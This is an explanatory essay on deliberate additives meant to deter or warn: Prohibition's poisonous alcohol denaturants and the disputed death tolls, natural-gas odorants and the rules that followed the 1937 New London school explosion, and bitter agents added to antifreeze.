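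Popular accounts tend to exaggerate how new the poisons were. Blum lists kerosene, mercury salts, formaldehyde, chloroform, nicotine, camphor and ether among the denaturants in use by mid-1927, along with as much as 10 percent methyl alcohol, the main ingredient of wood alcohol. But the other original formula had already called for 10 gallons of wood alcohol per 100 gallons of alcohol, and the government had approved nicotine, camphor and ether for particular trades well before Prohibition. The Treasury did make at least one important formula more toxic, but most of its methods were old.

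Wood alcohol is a poor deterrent because drinkers can't easily detect it. The Saturday Evening Post explains that it has no color or distinctive smell and tastes like ordinary alcohol. At first it only makes people drunk. The serious damage comes later, when the body turns it into a form of formaldehyde.

The Prohibition Unit's chief chemist said that nobody could taste denatured alcohol without realizing it was unfit to drink. In 1923, however, he had told *Time* that only a skilled chemist in a well-equipped laboratory could detect wood alcohol. Both statements may be true, because denatured alcohol fresh from the plant also contained substances that smelled or tasted foul. If a bootlegger removed those substances but left some of the wood alcohol, his customers drank the poison without a foul smell or taste to warn them.

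### New York at Christmas, 1926

Blanchard's *1926* (2025) reprints a wire report from December 27 that counted 11 deaths from poison liquor in New York over the holiday and 73 people treated in hospitals. Bellevue Hospital alone had admitted 63, some of them at risk of blindness or partial paralysis. Blum counts eight deaths by Christmas and another 23 in the next two days, 31 in all, while a medical journal's review of her book puts the total at 23. More people may have died after the wire report went out, but the higher totals come from much later accounts and differ from each other.

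Norris blamed most of the deaths on denatured alcohol that bootleggers had failed to redistill properly. He added that people were even drinking alcohol that pharmacies sold for heating, according to the Dominion's *Poison Liquor* (1926). The Taranaki Daily News' *Poison Alcohol* (1927) reports that Andrews also thought it safe to assume that officially denatured alcohol had caused most of the holiday deaths. The same newspaper printed a figure of 3,000 holiday deaths, which is probably a mistake because it is far above every other report.

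Blum presents the Christmas deaths as the first result of the harsher formulas, but the doubled dose of wood alcohol did not become compulsory until a week later. If denatured alcohol killed these people, it was probably made to the older formulas. The deaths are therefore better evidence against poisonous denaturants in general than against the January 1927 change.

The annual figures are harder to interpret. Blum says that poisonous alcohol made 1,200 people ill in New York City in 1926, killing 400 of them, and that deaths rose to 700 in 1927. Snopes quotes a higher figure of 750 deaths for 1926, from Edward Behr's book *Prohibition*. The city's Department of Health counted 770 deaths from "bad liquor" in 1927, according to the Evening Post's *Bad Liquor Deaths* (1928).

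The same newspaper item gives the city's death rate from alcoholism that year as 13 per 100,000. In a city of about 6 million people, that is almost the same number of deaths as the department's total. The total therefore seems to include everyone who died of alcoholism, some of whom may never have drunk wood alcohol. It was higher than in any of the ten "wet" years before Prohibition, so heavy drinking had clearly continued. But the apparent rise from 400 to 700 doesn't show that the new formula killed 300 more people, because drinking may have increased and the two figures may not count the same thing.

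### Where the figure of 10,000 deaths comes from

Many accounts state that the government's policy killed 10,000 Americans by 1933, but none of those discussed here explains where the number came from. Blum attributes it to "some estimates" without naming them. Snopes traced the claim to her article and noted that the article gave no source. The Saturday Evening Post credits Behr's book instead and says no one seems to know how the number was derived.

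The Post argues that the true figure must be at least in the thousands because 700 people died in 1927, but those deaths were in New York City and appear to include deaths from ordinary alcoholism. Blum says cities around the country had similar numbers, again without giving data. The estimate has also increased as it has been repeated. Ravenna (2025), in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned*, reports more than 10,000 deaths, while a caption in the same article gives "tens of thousands".

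The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* gives an average of 1,000 deaths a year from tainted alcohol of every kind, which would total almost 14,000 over the nearly fourteen years of Prohibition. Thousands of deaths from all poisonous liquor are therefore plausible, but 10,000 is not a reliable count of deaths from denaturants alone.

### Denaturants, wood alcohol and adulterated medicine

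A large share of the deaths did not involve denatured alcohol. Wood alcohol was also an industrial product, and criminals sometimes sold it as whiskey. By December 28, 1919, before the constitutional ban took effect, it had killed 91 people in 13 cities, according to The Chicago Sunday Tribune's *Fight Poison Liquor; 91 Die In 13 Cities* (1919). The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project traces about 100 deaths in New England that year to barrels stolen from a chemical company.

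Another outbreak of wood alcohol poisoning, around Buffalo in July 1926, killed 44 or 45 people in New York State and Ontario. US Deadly Events' *1926 — July 22-Aug 2, Wood Alcohol Poisonings, Buffalo, NY and vicinity* reprints newspaper reports that the sellers ignored chemists who had declared samples of the liquor poisonous. Police charged one man with murder. Changing the Treasury's formulas could not have prevented these deaths.

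In October 1928, 33 people died in three days in Manhattan. *Time*'s *No Beverage* attributes most of the deaths to a sudden switch from ordinary alcohol to wood alcohol in a cheap drink called "smoke". A federal grand jury declined to act because wood alcohol was a recognized poison, not a beverage, and federal law did not regulate its sale. Later writers quote this decision as if it had cleared the government over denatured alcohol. *Time* had already confused the two substances, telling readers in a footnote that wood alcohol was simply denatured "pure" alcohol.

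In late 1930, ten men in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, shared a dozen pint bottles. Seven died and the other three went blind. *Time* blamed wood alcohol that the Treasury used as a denaturant. That may be right, but the fact that every drinker died or went blind also fits another possibility, that the bottles contained wood alcohol that had never been in a denaturing plant.

The worst adulteration of the period was of Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that could be as much as 95 percent alcohol. The government required makers to include a large amount of bitter ginger resin so that people wouldn't drink it for pleasure. Ravenna explains that some makers replaced the resin with an industrial plasticizer that looked similar and was easier to drink. The plasticizer damaged the nervous system and left drinkers paralyzed or with a permanent limp. Estimates of the number affected run from 50,000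 to 100,000. These makers used the plasticizer to get around the resin requirement, so even a bittering rule that is harmless in itself can lead indirectly to serious harm.

Wood alcohol continued to kill people after Prohibition was repealed. US Deadly Events' *1935 — Jan 28-29, Alcohol Poisonings (anti-freeze)* records 32 deaths in upstate New York in January 1935, more than a year later.

### Norris, Wheeler and the Treasury

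Norris argued that the government knew its poison was not stopping people from drinking and knew what bootleggers were doing with the alcohol. He therefore held the government morally, though not legally, responsible for the deaths. Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey went further and called the policy "legalized murder".

Norris was right about what officials knew, because Andrews had told the Senate about diversion eight months before the Christmas deaths. His claim that the poison didn't stop drinking is harder to test. Denaturing must have made bootlegging more expensive, because bootleggers could otherwise have sold stolen industrial alcohol as it was. The more important question is whether poisonous denaturants worked better than merely disgusting ones. There seems to be no evidence that they did, and there is good reason to doubt it, since drinkers usually couldn't detect the poison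 and the bootleggers didn't have to drink it. The later fall in diversion had other causes.

Wayne Wheeler, who led the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby behind Prohibition, replied that the government had no obligation to provide drinkable alcohol when the Constitution prohibited it. He called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide". His first point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Norris, who was objecting to the poison, not asking for drinkable alcohol.

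The second point assumes that people knew what they were drinking. Those who drank heating alcohol presumably did. Others had read the headlines and took a chance on a bottle of gin, but they were not trying to die. Most could not find out what was in a particular bottle. The Saturday Evening Post adds that the League had lobbied to remove the "poison" warning from containers of industrial alcohol, which would have made an informed choice even harder. Wheeler also told the public that drinkers' willingness to gamble with their lives proved how ingrained the habit was, and if he was right, many of them were hardly choosing freely.

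Another member of the League called the deaths insignificant compared with those legal liquor had caused before Prohibition. This would be a serious argument if the poison had greatly reduced drinking, but nobody showed that it had. Death was also a disproportionate punishment, because the amendment prohibited making, selling and transporting liquor but not drinking it, and even people who broke the law could usually expect a fine.

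The Treasury's more practical defense was that American industry depended on denatured alcohol. Makers of lacquers and solvents alone used more than 12 million gallons a year. Government chemists had overseen denaturing since long before Prohibition, and Congress had named methyl alcohol as a denaturant in the 1906 Act. These facts are a good answer to the accusation that the government introduced the poison to kill drinkers, and Snopes found no evidence of that intent.

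This defense is weaker for the decision to double the wood alcohol in 1927, when officials already knew that people were drinking large amounts of diverted alcohol. Some officials also seem to have regarded the deaths as useful. Time quotes Seymour Lowman, who later held Andrews's post, as saying that bad liquor was quickly killing off drinkers on the margins of society, and that if this made the country sober, "a good job will have been done."

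An additive that injures people who ignore it is easiest to defend when they can recognize the danger and have a safe alternative. Both conditions mostly held in 1906. By 1926, bootleggers had often removed the warning before the alcohol reached the drinker, and few people could buy liquor they knew to be safe. The bootleggers were more directly to blame than the Treasury, but the Treasury could have predicted their behavior and taken it into account when it chose the additive.

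Those few people were mainly the rich. Ravenna notes that wealthier Americans could get medicinal whiskey or go drinking on a cruise. Andrews told senators that each doctor received 1,200 blank liquor prescriptions a year and that some doctors sold them. According to Today in History's *January 10, 1927 Poisoned Hooch* (2021), Norris said the most likely victims were people who could not "afford expensive protection". There are no figures for deaths by income, but the "smoke" that killed people on Manhattan's Lower East Side waterfront in 1928 cost 5 or 10 cents a glass.

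### The search for a less poisonous denaturant

The Christmas deaths put pressure on the Treasury to find a milder denaturant. In early January 1927 Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon urged the government to remove the poison as quickly as possible, and the American Chemical Society asked its members to suggest alternatives. According to *Denatured Alcohol Under Inventory*, a brief newspaper report, Andrews did not apologize for using wood alcohol but hoped to make alcohol undrinkable by less poisonous means. Chemists at the Prohibition Unit were testing five other formulas.

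In January 1927 a House committee report (Graham, 1927, *Request for certain information from Treasury Department*) opposed a request for Treasury information about the poisoning of alcohol. The Senate, however, adopted a resolution by Edwards asking what part the Anti-Saloon League had played in choosing the poisonous denaturants, according to Time's *The Senate*. Each year opponents of Prohibition proposed to stop the use of lethal additives, and the dry majority in Congress outvoted them.

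Norris came to see the Treasury's difficulty. "Let us not blame the Government too harshly," he wrote, because nobody had yet found a practical way to make alcohol unfit for drinking but still usable in business without making it somewhat poisonous.

In late 1930, after a three-year search, Treasury chemists announced a possible answer: alcotate, a by-product of petroleum refining. James Doran, the director of the Bureau of Industrial Alcohol, said it smelled rather like "spoiled eggs and garlic". It would make drinkers very sick but would not kill or blind them, and Doran was confident that bootleggers could not separate it from the alcohol.

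Supporters and opponents of Prohibition both welcomed alcotate. Dry members of Congress joked that anyone who drank it was choosing all the effects of a sea voyage, while Fiorello La Guardia, a leading opponent of Prohibition, called it "but one concession". The Treasury planned to start using it around January 1, 1931, four years after doubling the wood alcohol. There seem to be no figures on whether alcotate had reduced poisonings by the time Prohibition was repealed in December 1933. Methyl alcohol is still a permitted denaturant in the United States.

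## Odorants in natural gas

While Treasury chemists were looking for a foul additive to deter people from drinking industrial alcohol, the federal Bureau of Mines was looking for one to warn people of gas leaks. An odorant only warns, so the people who smell it have to put out flames, leave the building and call the gas company themselves.

Natural gas needs an odorant because it is mostly methane, which has no smell. Gas from some wells also contains smelly sulfur compounds, but processing plants remove most of them. Several older fuel gases smelled strongly enough to reveal a leak, a warning that towns lost when they switched to natural gas. Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues (1930) wrote in *Use of Ethyl Mercaptan to Detect Leaks in Natural-Gas Distribution Systems* that gas workers and customers used smell more widely than any other method to find leaks of the older gases.

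### Choosing a smell

Gas companies added odorants to their product long before any law required it. Dunn (2016), in *Fuel Gas Odorization*, dates the practice to the 1880s, when producers put ethyl mercaptan, a sulfur compound with a powerful stench, into water gas. Water gas is a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Both are odorless and carbon monoxide is very poisonous, so the odorant could protect customers from poisoning as well as explosions.

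The Bureau of Mines also studied smells as a way to warn miners of fire. Time's *Mine Stench* explains that mines commonly used flashing electric lights as a warning, but busy miners often didn't notice them, and an accident could cut the power. The smell from a little odorous liquid in the air supply could reach every part of the largest mine within minutes. In 1918 the bureau experimented at the Granite Mountain shaft in Butte, Montana, where a fire had killed 162 men because the warning spread too slowly. Pleasant smells failed because miners didn't run when they smelled violets or roses. Butyl mercaptan, which smells like garlic, worked much better. A warning smell evidently has to be unpleasant and out of place as well as strong.

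Between 1919 and 1931 the bureau published several studies of warning agents for fuel gas, and the American Gas Association took part in the later ones. In *Intensities of odors and irritating effects of warning agents*, Katz and Talbert (1930) examined how strongly the candidate agents smelled and how much they irritated people.

The bureau also tested an odorant outside the laboratory. The manager of a gas company's distribution systems in Franklin and Middletown, Ohio, had asked for help finding leaks, so Sayers and colleagues used ethyl mercaptan there. They particularly wanted to know whether the smell would pass through soil and reveal leaks in buried pipes. The company had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it couldn't sell gas that leaked. Like the tax exemption for denatured alcohol, this incentive gave a business some reason to want the altered product.

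The 1931 study *Warning Agents for Fuel Gases* compared odorants with substances that irritate the eyes or nose and substances that cause sneezing. Someone with a poor sense of smell may still notice their eyes watering, and a sneezing fit is harder to ignore than a faint odor. But according to Dunn, many candidates were too toxic or too corrosive to use. Ethyl mercaptan ranked first because it was the most effective at causing people to complain about leaks. Crotonaldehyde, an irritant, ranked second.

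Complaints were a sensible measure because an odorant protects people only if they report the smell at home, which they may not do even if they can detect it in a laboratory. Many later odorant tests were less demanding and measured only whether people could detect the smell when they were trying to.

### The New London school explosion

By 1937 many utilities were adding odorants voluntarily, but no state required them until after an explosion at a school in New London, a town in the East Texas oilfield.

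Crump (2024), in *When Natural Gas Had No Smell*, describes what happened using the investigators' reports. Oil money had made the school district one of the country's wealthiest rural districts. During construction, the school board had replaced a planned central boiler with cheaper gas heaters in individual rooms. A pipe in the crawlspace under the main floor supplied the heaters through 96 connections. In January 1937, the board stopped buying gas from a utility and tapped a pipeline that carried leftover gas from a nearby processing plant. The plant's owner burned off most of this gas and usually ignored people who took some. The board expected to save about $250 a month. Two bus drivers, a janitor and a local welder made the connection.

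Students and teachers complained of headaches in the week before the explosion. On March 18 the superintendent and several board members met to look for the cause. A janitor searched the crawlspace that morning and lit a match to see better, but nothing happened. Near the end of the school day a teacher switched on an electric sander in the workshop next to the crawlspace. A spark from the switch ignited the gas, and the explosion lifted the floor, buckled the walls and brought down the roof.

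The 1937 school explosion in New London, Texas, probably killed 294 people. The federal investigator's report, *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937* (Parker, 1937), gives 280 pupils and 14 teachers. Crump gives 270 students and 24 adults, the same total, and Texas Highways' *The New London Museum Recalls the Most Deadly School Tragedy* gives 294 as the final official count. The first newspaper reports put the number as high as 670.

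Other counts differ partly because some victims died later. The state's historical marker, transcribed in Texas Historical Commission's *New London School Explosion*, gives an estimate of 296 instant deaths and a final total of 311. Texas Public Radio's *Remembering the New London School Explosion* (2012) reports a range of 296 to 319 and explains that an exact count is impossible because many families were transient oil workers and the blast destroyed the school's records. Dunn's figure of 239 is far below the rest and may be a slip for 293, the number in *Gas Utilities and Pipeline Safety*, a history of the state regulator.

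Investigators never learned what caused the leak because the explosion had destroyed the plumbing. They concluded that the change of supply was not directly to blame, since the new gas was not much more explosive than the old. They criticized the large, poorly ventilated crawlspace and the lack of any way to notice a leak. The court of inquiry found no grounds to charge anybody, as no one had broken a law, and recommended new safety laws.

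An odorant might well have saved the school if the leak had been under way for days, because people were already looking for the cause of the headaches and a strong smell would have led them to the crawlspace. But the leak may have started only after the janitor's search, which would have left a few hours for the smell to reach the classrooms. An ordinary petroleum smell would have been no use, so the odorant had to smell different from anything else in the town. Crump notes that the leftover gas may have had a slight odor of its own, but that people surrounded by oil wells smelled petroleum all the time.

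On March 22, four days after the explosion, a newspaper reported that the Texas House had suspended its rules so that Representative Fred Knetsch could introduce an odorant bill, according to TXOGA's *The Evolution of the Texas Railroad Commission* (2018). The legislature passed it as House Bill 1017, which let the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, write the detailed rules. The commission began to enforce them on July 27. Texas was the first state with such a law, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *New London Texas School Explosion*, and others soon followed.

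Texas could move this fast because the legislature only had to make a known practice compulsory. The Bureau of Mines had already compared odorants, and utilities had experience with them. A few months later, Peerless Manufacturing was shipping a device that adjusted the dose to the flow and pressure of the gas. Congress did not pass the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act until 1968, and the federal odorant rule dates from 1970.

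### The one-fifth rule

The federal rule is section 192.625 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to every distribution line, the kind of pipeline that serves homes and businesses. According to eCFR's *Odorization of gas*, the gas must smell strongly enough for "a person with a normal sense of smell" to detect it readily at one-fifth of the lower explosive limit. That limit is the smallest share of gas in air that can ignite. For natural gas it is about 5 percent:

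5% ÷ 5 = 1%

The gas must smell strongly enough that a person with a normal sense of smell easily notices it when it makes up 1 percent of the air. In laboratory tests, the gas from New London exploded at concentrations of about 4 to 13 percent, so the equivalent threshold there would have been about 0.8 percent, one-fifth of the lowest explosive concentration.

The margin is meant to give people time to act. Suppose that gas leaks at 1 cubic meter an hour into a closed room that holds 50 cubic meters of air. After half an hour the air is about 1 percent gas, and people should smell it. The concentration reaches 5 percent after about two and a half hours, so they have about two hours. If the leak is ten times as fast, they have only 12 minutes. This assumes that the gas spreads evenly. But gas can collect near the ceiling or in a closed space, as it did in New London, and part of a building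 can become explosive while the rest hardly smells.

The rule specifies a result and lets the gas company decide how to achieve it. The rules for denatured alcohol list gallons of each additive, but the Alabama Public Service Commission's *Odorization Issues*, a set of training slides for gas operators, notes that the federal code sets no minimum dose of odorant. This lets companies allow for differences in their gas and pipes, but it also makes compliance depend on a judgment about what people notice. Using a dictionary, the trainers interpreted "readily detectable" to mean that an ordinary family member should recognize the smell quickly and take appropriate action.

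The amount of odorant also has an informal upper limit. The rule prohibits "wide variations" in the amount. Federal officials explained in 1973 that they didn't want companies to vary the dose enough to cause "unwarranted public reaction". When gas smells too strong, people report tiny, harmless leaks.

The odorant must not harm people, pipes or other materials at the dose the company uses, and it must not produce toxic or corrosive fumes when it burns. At most 2.5 parts of it may dissolve in 100 parts of water, presumably so that moisture in the pipes doesn't wash it out. For industrial alcohol, by contrast, Congress had named a poison as the standard additive. Gas customers breathe traces of the odorant and its fumes in normal use, and the odorant warns of leaks just as well without harming people who fail to notice it.

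### How inspectors check a smell

Gas companies have to show both that they added the odorant and that people can smell it at the other end of the pipe. Texas's rules on adding odorant, in the version Justia published in March 2024, require a gas company to record at least once a quarter how much odorant it had, how much it added and how much gas it treated. The company must also keep a list of its injection equipment with the location, model and last service date of each device.

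The Alabama Public Service Commission warns that injection rates alone are not sufficient proof that gas smells, because odorant can disappear on the way to the customer. The federal rule therefore requires companies to take periodic samples with an instrument that finds the percentage of gas in air at which the smell becomes readily detectable. The usual device mixes gas and air in known proportions, and a tester sniffs the mixture. Texas requires this test at least once a calendar year at points far from the injection equipment. Companies that receive gas with the odorant already in it must test every quarter.

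Operators of small systems can use a simpler method. The operator of an apartment complex, for example, may buy gas through one master meter and pipe it to the tenants. These operators can get written confirmation of the odorant level from their supplier and then do sniff tests at the far ends of their own pipes.

Age, smoking, colds and allergies all affect the sense of smell, so the Alabama slides advise companies to screen their testers, for instance with a 40-item smell test from the University of Pennsylvania. The slides mention that some operators send two people to get a more conclusive result. They also list warning signs for auditors, including erratic readings at one location and readings that never vary, the latter probably because they suggest that somebody is filling in the form without doing the test.

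State inspectors can review all these records. Companies also face lawsuits, and the Alabama slides list liability alongside the regulations as a reason to odorize. Dunn writes that after a gas explosion, many forensic engineers first ask whether anyone noticed a smell, and if not, why not. A company that can't produce its test results is then in a weak position, so it has a reason to keep good records even if inspectors rarely visit.

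### How the warning fails when nobody attacks it

*The Smell of Danger* (American Association of Chemistry Teachers, 2021) describes a propane accident on the night of June 24, 1983. A man named Stuckey went into his mother's dark kitchen to fetch an extension cord, not knowing that propane had leaked into the room. When he struck his cigarette lighter, a fireball engulfed him.

A gas odorant can fail to warn people even if nobody tampers with it. The warning works only if the gas contains enough odorant, the odorant reaches a person, and that person can smell it, recognizes it and responds sensibly. If each of these five steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a warning can fail often without having any single serious weakness. Any safeguard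 that only reveals a problem can fail in the same way, including watermarks and other ways of tracing AI models.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't add enough odorant. In 2010 several propane sellers in New England received loads with too little ethyl mercaptan, according to Oil & Energy's *Does Your Gas Stink*. People discovered the shortage only after an explosion caused deaths and severe injuries. Local, state and federal authorities then shut a number of storage plants until the owners could prove that their propane contained enough odorant. The sellers had relied on the odorant being added before the propane reached them. A single failure at that stage can remove the warning from many homes at once, whereas a faulty pipe usually endangers one building.

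Odorant can also disappear from the gas after the company adds it, which engineers call odor fade. Even a modest loss by weight can matter because the dose is very small. Crippen, Hill and colleagues (2013) ran many of the tests in *Odorant Effectiveness*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, with 2 parts per million of a common mercaptan. When gas with that dose makes up 1 percent of the air in a room, the air contains only 20 parts per billion of odorant.

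Gas is particularly likely to lose its odorant in new pipe. Odorants can stick to the inner wall of a pipe or soak into it, and mercaptans react with rust and with mill scale, the flaky layer that manufacturing leaves on new steel. In some of the experiments, the mercaptan turned into a different sulfur compound. Crippen and colleagues compared used steel, new steel and plastic pipe, varied the temperature, and tested the effects of water, oxygen and other substances that may be present in gas. They also monitored "pickling", in which a company treats a new pipe with extra odorant until the walls stop taking it up.

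A worker who clears the air out of newly installed pipes or a new appliance is therefore relying on smell when it is least reliable. Soil can also absorb odorant from gas that leaks from a buried main and seeps into a basement. The Alabama slides recommend testing in places that reflect these weaknesses, including new construction, stretches with low or changing flow, spots downstream of where liquids collect, and the point farthest from the injection equipment.

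### People who don't notice

Even a full dose of odorant doesn't warn everybody. *Smell of danger*, a Yale University analysis of propane odorants, accepts that laboratory tests imply the average person can smell leaking propane before it reaches one-fifth of its flammable limit, but criticizes the tests for generally ignoring or excluding people with a poor sense of smell, especially the elderly. The legal standard is also based on a person with a normal sense of smell, so a company can comply fully even if some elderly customers can't smell a leak in their homes.

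Some people can smell the odorant when asked to but otherwise fail to notice or identify it. According to the Yale analysis, elderly men are especially vulnerable to this. For *Human Evaluations of Warning Odorants in Propane* (1982), Brinkman, Goetzinger and colleagues exposed people to several odorants at a US Department of Energy laboratory, varying the concentrations and surroundings. Distraction, unfamiliar surroundings and previous training all had significant effects. The researchers therefore distinguished between the amount of odorant that people *can* detect and the amount that they *will* detect.

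This distinction is a strong objection to relying on the one-fifth rule alone. Professional testers know what they are smelling for, while a customer may be cooking dinner or watching television. The rule allows for some of this difference by requiring that the gas be "readily detectable", which means its smell must be stronger than the faintest a person can perceive, but the testers are still paying attention in a way that a customer may not be.

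People also get used to smells, so someone sitting in a room while gas slowly builds up may stop noticing an odor that would be obvious to a visitor. Sleep is a more serious problem because smells don't reliably wake people, and gas from a leak that begins at midnight can build up for hours.

The Yale analysis suggested higher doses, blends that reach customers more evenly and odorants that people adapt to less. Raising the dose is the easiest of these, but it would produce more false alarms. According to the analysis, researchers had no standard way to test warning smells and had not specified what would make one better than another, and the odorants themselves would not improve without progress on these problems. The analysis recommended teaching customers about the risk in any case, which fits Brinkman and colleagues' finding that training matters.

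An electronic gas detector avoids many of these difficulties. It responds to the gas itself, so it can work after the odorant has faded, and its alarm can wake people or alert someone who can't smell. After reviewing the properties of fuel gases and several decades of odorant tests, Dunn concluded that detectors offer customers an added level of safety. A detector supplements the odorant rather than replacing it, because an odorant reaches every customer without any effort, while a detector protects only the household that buys one, installs it in the right place and keeps it working. Natural gas rises and propane sinks, so a detector near the ceiling may miss a propane leak.

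### What it costs, and which lines are exempt

The odorant itself is probably a minor expense because the doses are tiny, but companies also have to buy and service injection equipment, test the gas, keep records and answer calls. Federal rules require them to respond promptly to reports of a gas smell in or near a building, whether or not the leak turns out to be serious. Some reports are false alarms, because other things smell of sulfur and a spill of concentrated odorant can produce a rush of calls and complaints even when no gas has escaped. Companies can't discourage such calls, because a customer who feels foolish after a false alarm may not report the next leak.

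Sulfur odorants cause the most trouble in factories, where they can spoil a product, weaken a catalyst or prevent a chemical reaction from finishing. The federal rule lists all three as grounds for exempting a transmission line, a large pipeline that carries gas over long distances. This exemption covers only lines that were already delivering gas without odorant to the plant before May 5, 1975. The rule makes similar allowances for lines to storage fields, processing plants and dehydration plants.

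US regulators sort pipeline routes into four classes according to the buildings nearby, and they require odorant in transmission lines only in the two most built-up classes. Even there, a line is exempt if at least half of its length downstream runs through the two less built-up classes. The Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Natural Gas Odorization* traces the requirement for transmission lines to a 1975 amendment. A leak in open country is less likely to fill a room where people live, but people living beside an unodorized line get no warning from smell.

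None of these exemptions applies to distribution lines. If a company supplies a town from an exempt pipeline, it has to add odorant before the gas enters the local network.

Texas exempts gas for chemical plants, irrigation pumps and oilfield work, among other uses, from its odorant requirement. But anyone who also uses that gas to cook or to heat homes or offices must add odorant. The supplier must make sure that gas for people living on an oil lease has odorant before they use it. These provisions address something close to the New London case, in which a school used industrial waste gas for heating. They still depend on someone knowing about the connection, so a school that tapped a line informally, as New London did, could escape the rule by accident.

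### Does it save lives?

Crump believes that odorizers have "likely saved countless lives", and Becky Tyner, the archivist of the New London museum, describes the odorizer on display there as the victims' legacy. They are probably right that odorants have saved many people, but neither gives a figure, and one would be hard to calculate. When a family smells gas and leaves the house, the leak is usually repaired without appearing in accident statistics. Comparing explosions before and after 1937 would not isolate the effect of odorants, because natural gas use spread across the country while building codes, appliances and the licensing of plumbers and engineers also changed.

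The indirect evidence for odorants is better than for most of the alterations to alcohol. Gas companies can count the leaks that customers report and check how many are real, and the Alabama slides recommend including these reports in an audit. Each real leak found by smell shows that the warning worked from beginning to end, but not that the leak would otherwise have exploded. The counts also omit leaks that nobody smelled, so a company with few reports may have sound pipes or weak odorant.

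### Odorants for hydrogen

Hydrogen, which companies and governments are considering for heating and vehicles, is also odorless. The federal odorant rule applies to any combustible gas, so hydrogen in a distribution line needs an odorant too. Hydrogen can ignite at about 4 percent in air, so people must be able to smell it at one-fifth of that, or 0.8 percent, which is slightly stricter than the threshold for natural gas.

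Sulfur is again the difficulty, because it damages the catalysts in many fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity. A mercaptan that is harmless in a boiler could ruin a car's fuel cell. Either users would have to remove the odorant just before the fuel cell, which adds cost and means a leak in the last stretch of pipe would have no smell, or suppliers would need a sulfur-free odorant. Researchers are looking for one, but it also has to smell enough like a gas leak for people to recognize it. For now, the federal rule exempts transmission lines that carry hydrogen as a raw material for manufacturing.

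## Bittering agents in antifreeze and household products

A bittering agent works only once the product is in someone's mouth, so it has to make them stop before they swallow a dangerous amount, whereas a gas odorant can warn people before the gas harms them. Bittering agents are best known for their use in antifreeze. Researchers have compared real antifreeze poisonings with and without a bittering agent, but few have made similar comparisons for denaturants or odorants.

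Most antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, a sweet liquid with no smell. The body converts it into acids that can cause vomiting, confusion and kidney damage (Jobson, Hogan and colleagues, *Clinical Features of Reported Ethylene Glycol Exposures in the United States*, 2015). California officials warned in 2001 that one or two ounces of antifreeze could kill a small child and a teaspoon could kill a cat. Their report appears in the record of a Senate hearing (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *S. 1110, The Engine Coolant and Antifreeze Bittering Agent Act of 2005*, 2006).

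### Denatonium benzoate

The usual bittering agent is denatonium benzoate, a derivative of the anesthetic lidocaine often sold as Bitrex. Chemists at an Edinburgh company, now called Macfarlan Smith, discovered it in 1958 while working on local anesthetics. According to *Denatonium Benzoate Use to Mitigate Pesticide Ingestion* (1995), companies had by then used it as an alcohol denaturant for more than 30 years. Danish pig farmers were also early users, putting it on pigs' tails to stop other pigs from biting them.

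People can taste denatonium benzoate at 50 parts per billion, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *Taste aversive agents*. Oregon's antifreeze law requires 30 to 50 parts per million (ppm), which is 600 to 1,000 times as much but still only about 0.13 to 0.21 grams per gallon. The dose is far above the taste threshold because the product has to taste disgusting, not just odd, and because antifreeze's sweetness hides some of the bitterness. Denatonium makes plain water repellent at 1 to 10 ppm, but most consumer products need 30 to 100 ppm, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Antifreeze Bittering Act of 2006* (2006).

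Humans reject bitter tastes from birth, probably because many poisonous plants are bitter. *Age-Related Differences in Bitter Taste and Efficacy of Bitter Blockers* suggests that this sense may be sharpest in childhood, when accidental poisoning is most likely. But denatonium benzoate has no smell, so a child has no warning before the first sip.

### Taste tests with young children

Sibert and Frude (1991), in *Bittering agents in the prevention of accidental poisoning*, offered orange juice containing 10 ppm of denatonium benzoate to 33 children aged 17 to 36 months. Thirty drank some, but only seven drank more than 10 grams, or about two teaspoons. If the other 23 had drunk as little antifreeze, they would have swallowed less than the one or two ounces that worried the California officials. However, seven out of 30 is a large share, and Sibert and Frude recommended the additive only for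 products of mild to moderate toxicity.

In an earlier experiment with a comparison group, *Research on the Effectiveness of Denatonium Benzoate as a Deterrent*, Berning, Griffith and Wild (1982) gave 108 children aged 18 to 47 months a weak, soapy-tasting liquid either with or without denatonium benzoate. Children who got the bitter version drank significantly less, and fewer accepted a second taste. Berning and colleagues expected the additive to make children less likely to take several swallows of detergent, but not to rule it out.

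These results are convincing within limits, but Klein-Schwartz (1991), in *Denatonium benzoate*, found only three such studies of children, two with orange juice and one with detergent. Each child took one test, with limited time to drink. A toddler alone in a garage may have longer with the bottle.

Two companies reached less favorable conclusions. Procter & Gamble concluded in 1990 that denatonium benzoate did not reduce how often people swallowed a product. Swallows of more than an ounce were rare and made up a similar share of cases with and without the additive. In 1991 Texaco reported no evidence that Bitrex made antifreeze repellent. Both companies sold products that a bittering law might affect, so they had some interest in these conclusions.

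### How bitter antifreeze became law

Oregon passed the first state law on bittering agents in 1991. Federal law already required child-resistant packaging for many products, but Oregon Revised Statutes' *Public Health Programs and Activities* gives two reasons why legislators wanted further protection. Many toxic products were exempt from the packaging rules, and most poisonings happened while someone was using the product, when the cap was presumably off. The second reason is the best argument for a bittering agent, because the agent still works when the bottle is open.

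The Oregon law covered antifreeze and windshield washer fluid. It applied to products made in or after July 1993, according to Oregon Revised Statutes' *Aversive agent required* (2021). But researchers who later studied the law's effects used 1995 as the starting date.

Animal welfare groups did most of the lobbying in other states. The Doris Day Animal League, which had 350,000 members, persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill in 1993, but the governor vetoed it. In 2000 a Californian named Lauren Ward lost her dog Angus to antifreeze and took up the campaign, and the state adopted a law in 2002. New Mexico followed in 2005 after Scooby, a golden retriever famous for surviving a gunshot to the face, drank antifreeze while recovering and died. The bill's sponsor in the state house had also lost her own dog to antifreeze.

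For years, antifreeze makers fought state bills to require a bittering agent in their products. In July 2004 their trade association wrote that such requirements had "no demonstrated scientific basis". By the end of that year, the industry was working with the Doris Day Animal League on a federal bill to require the additive nationwide.

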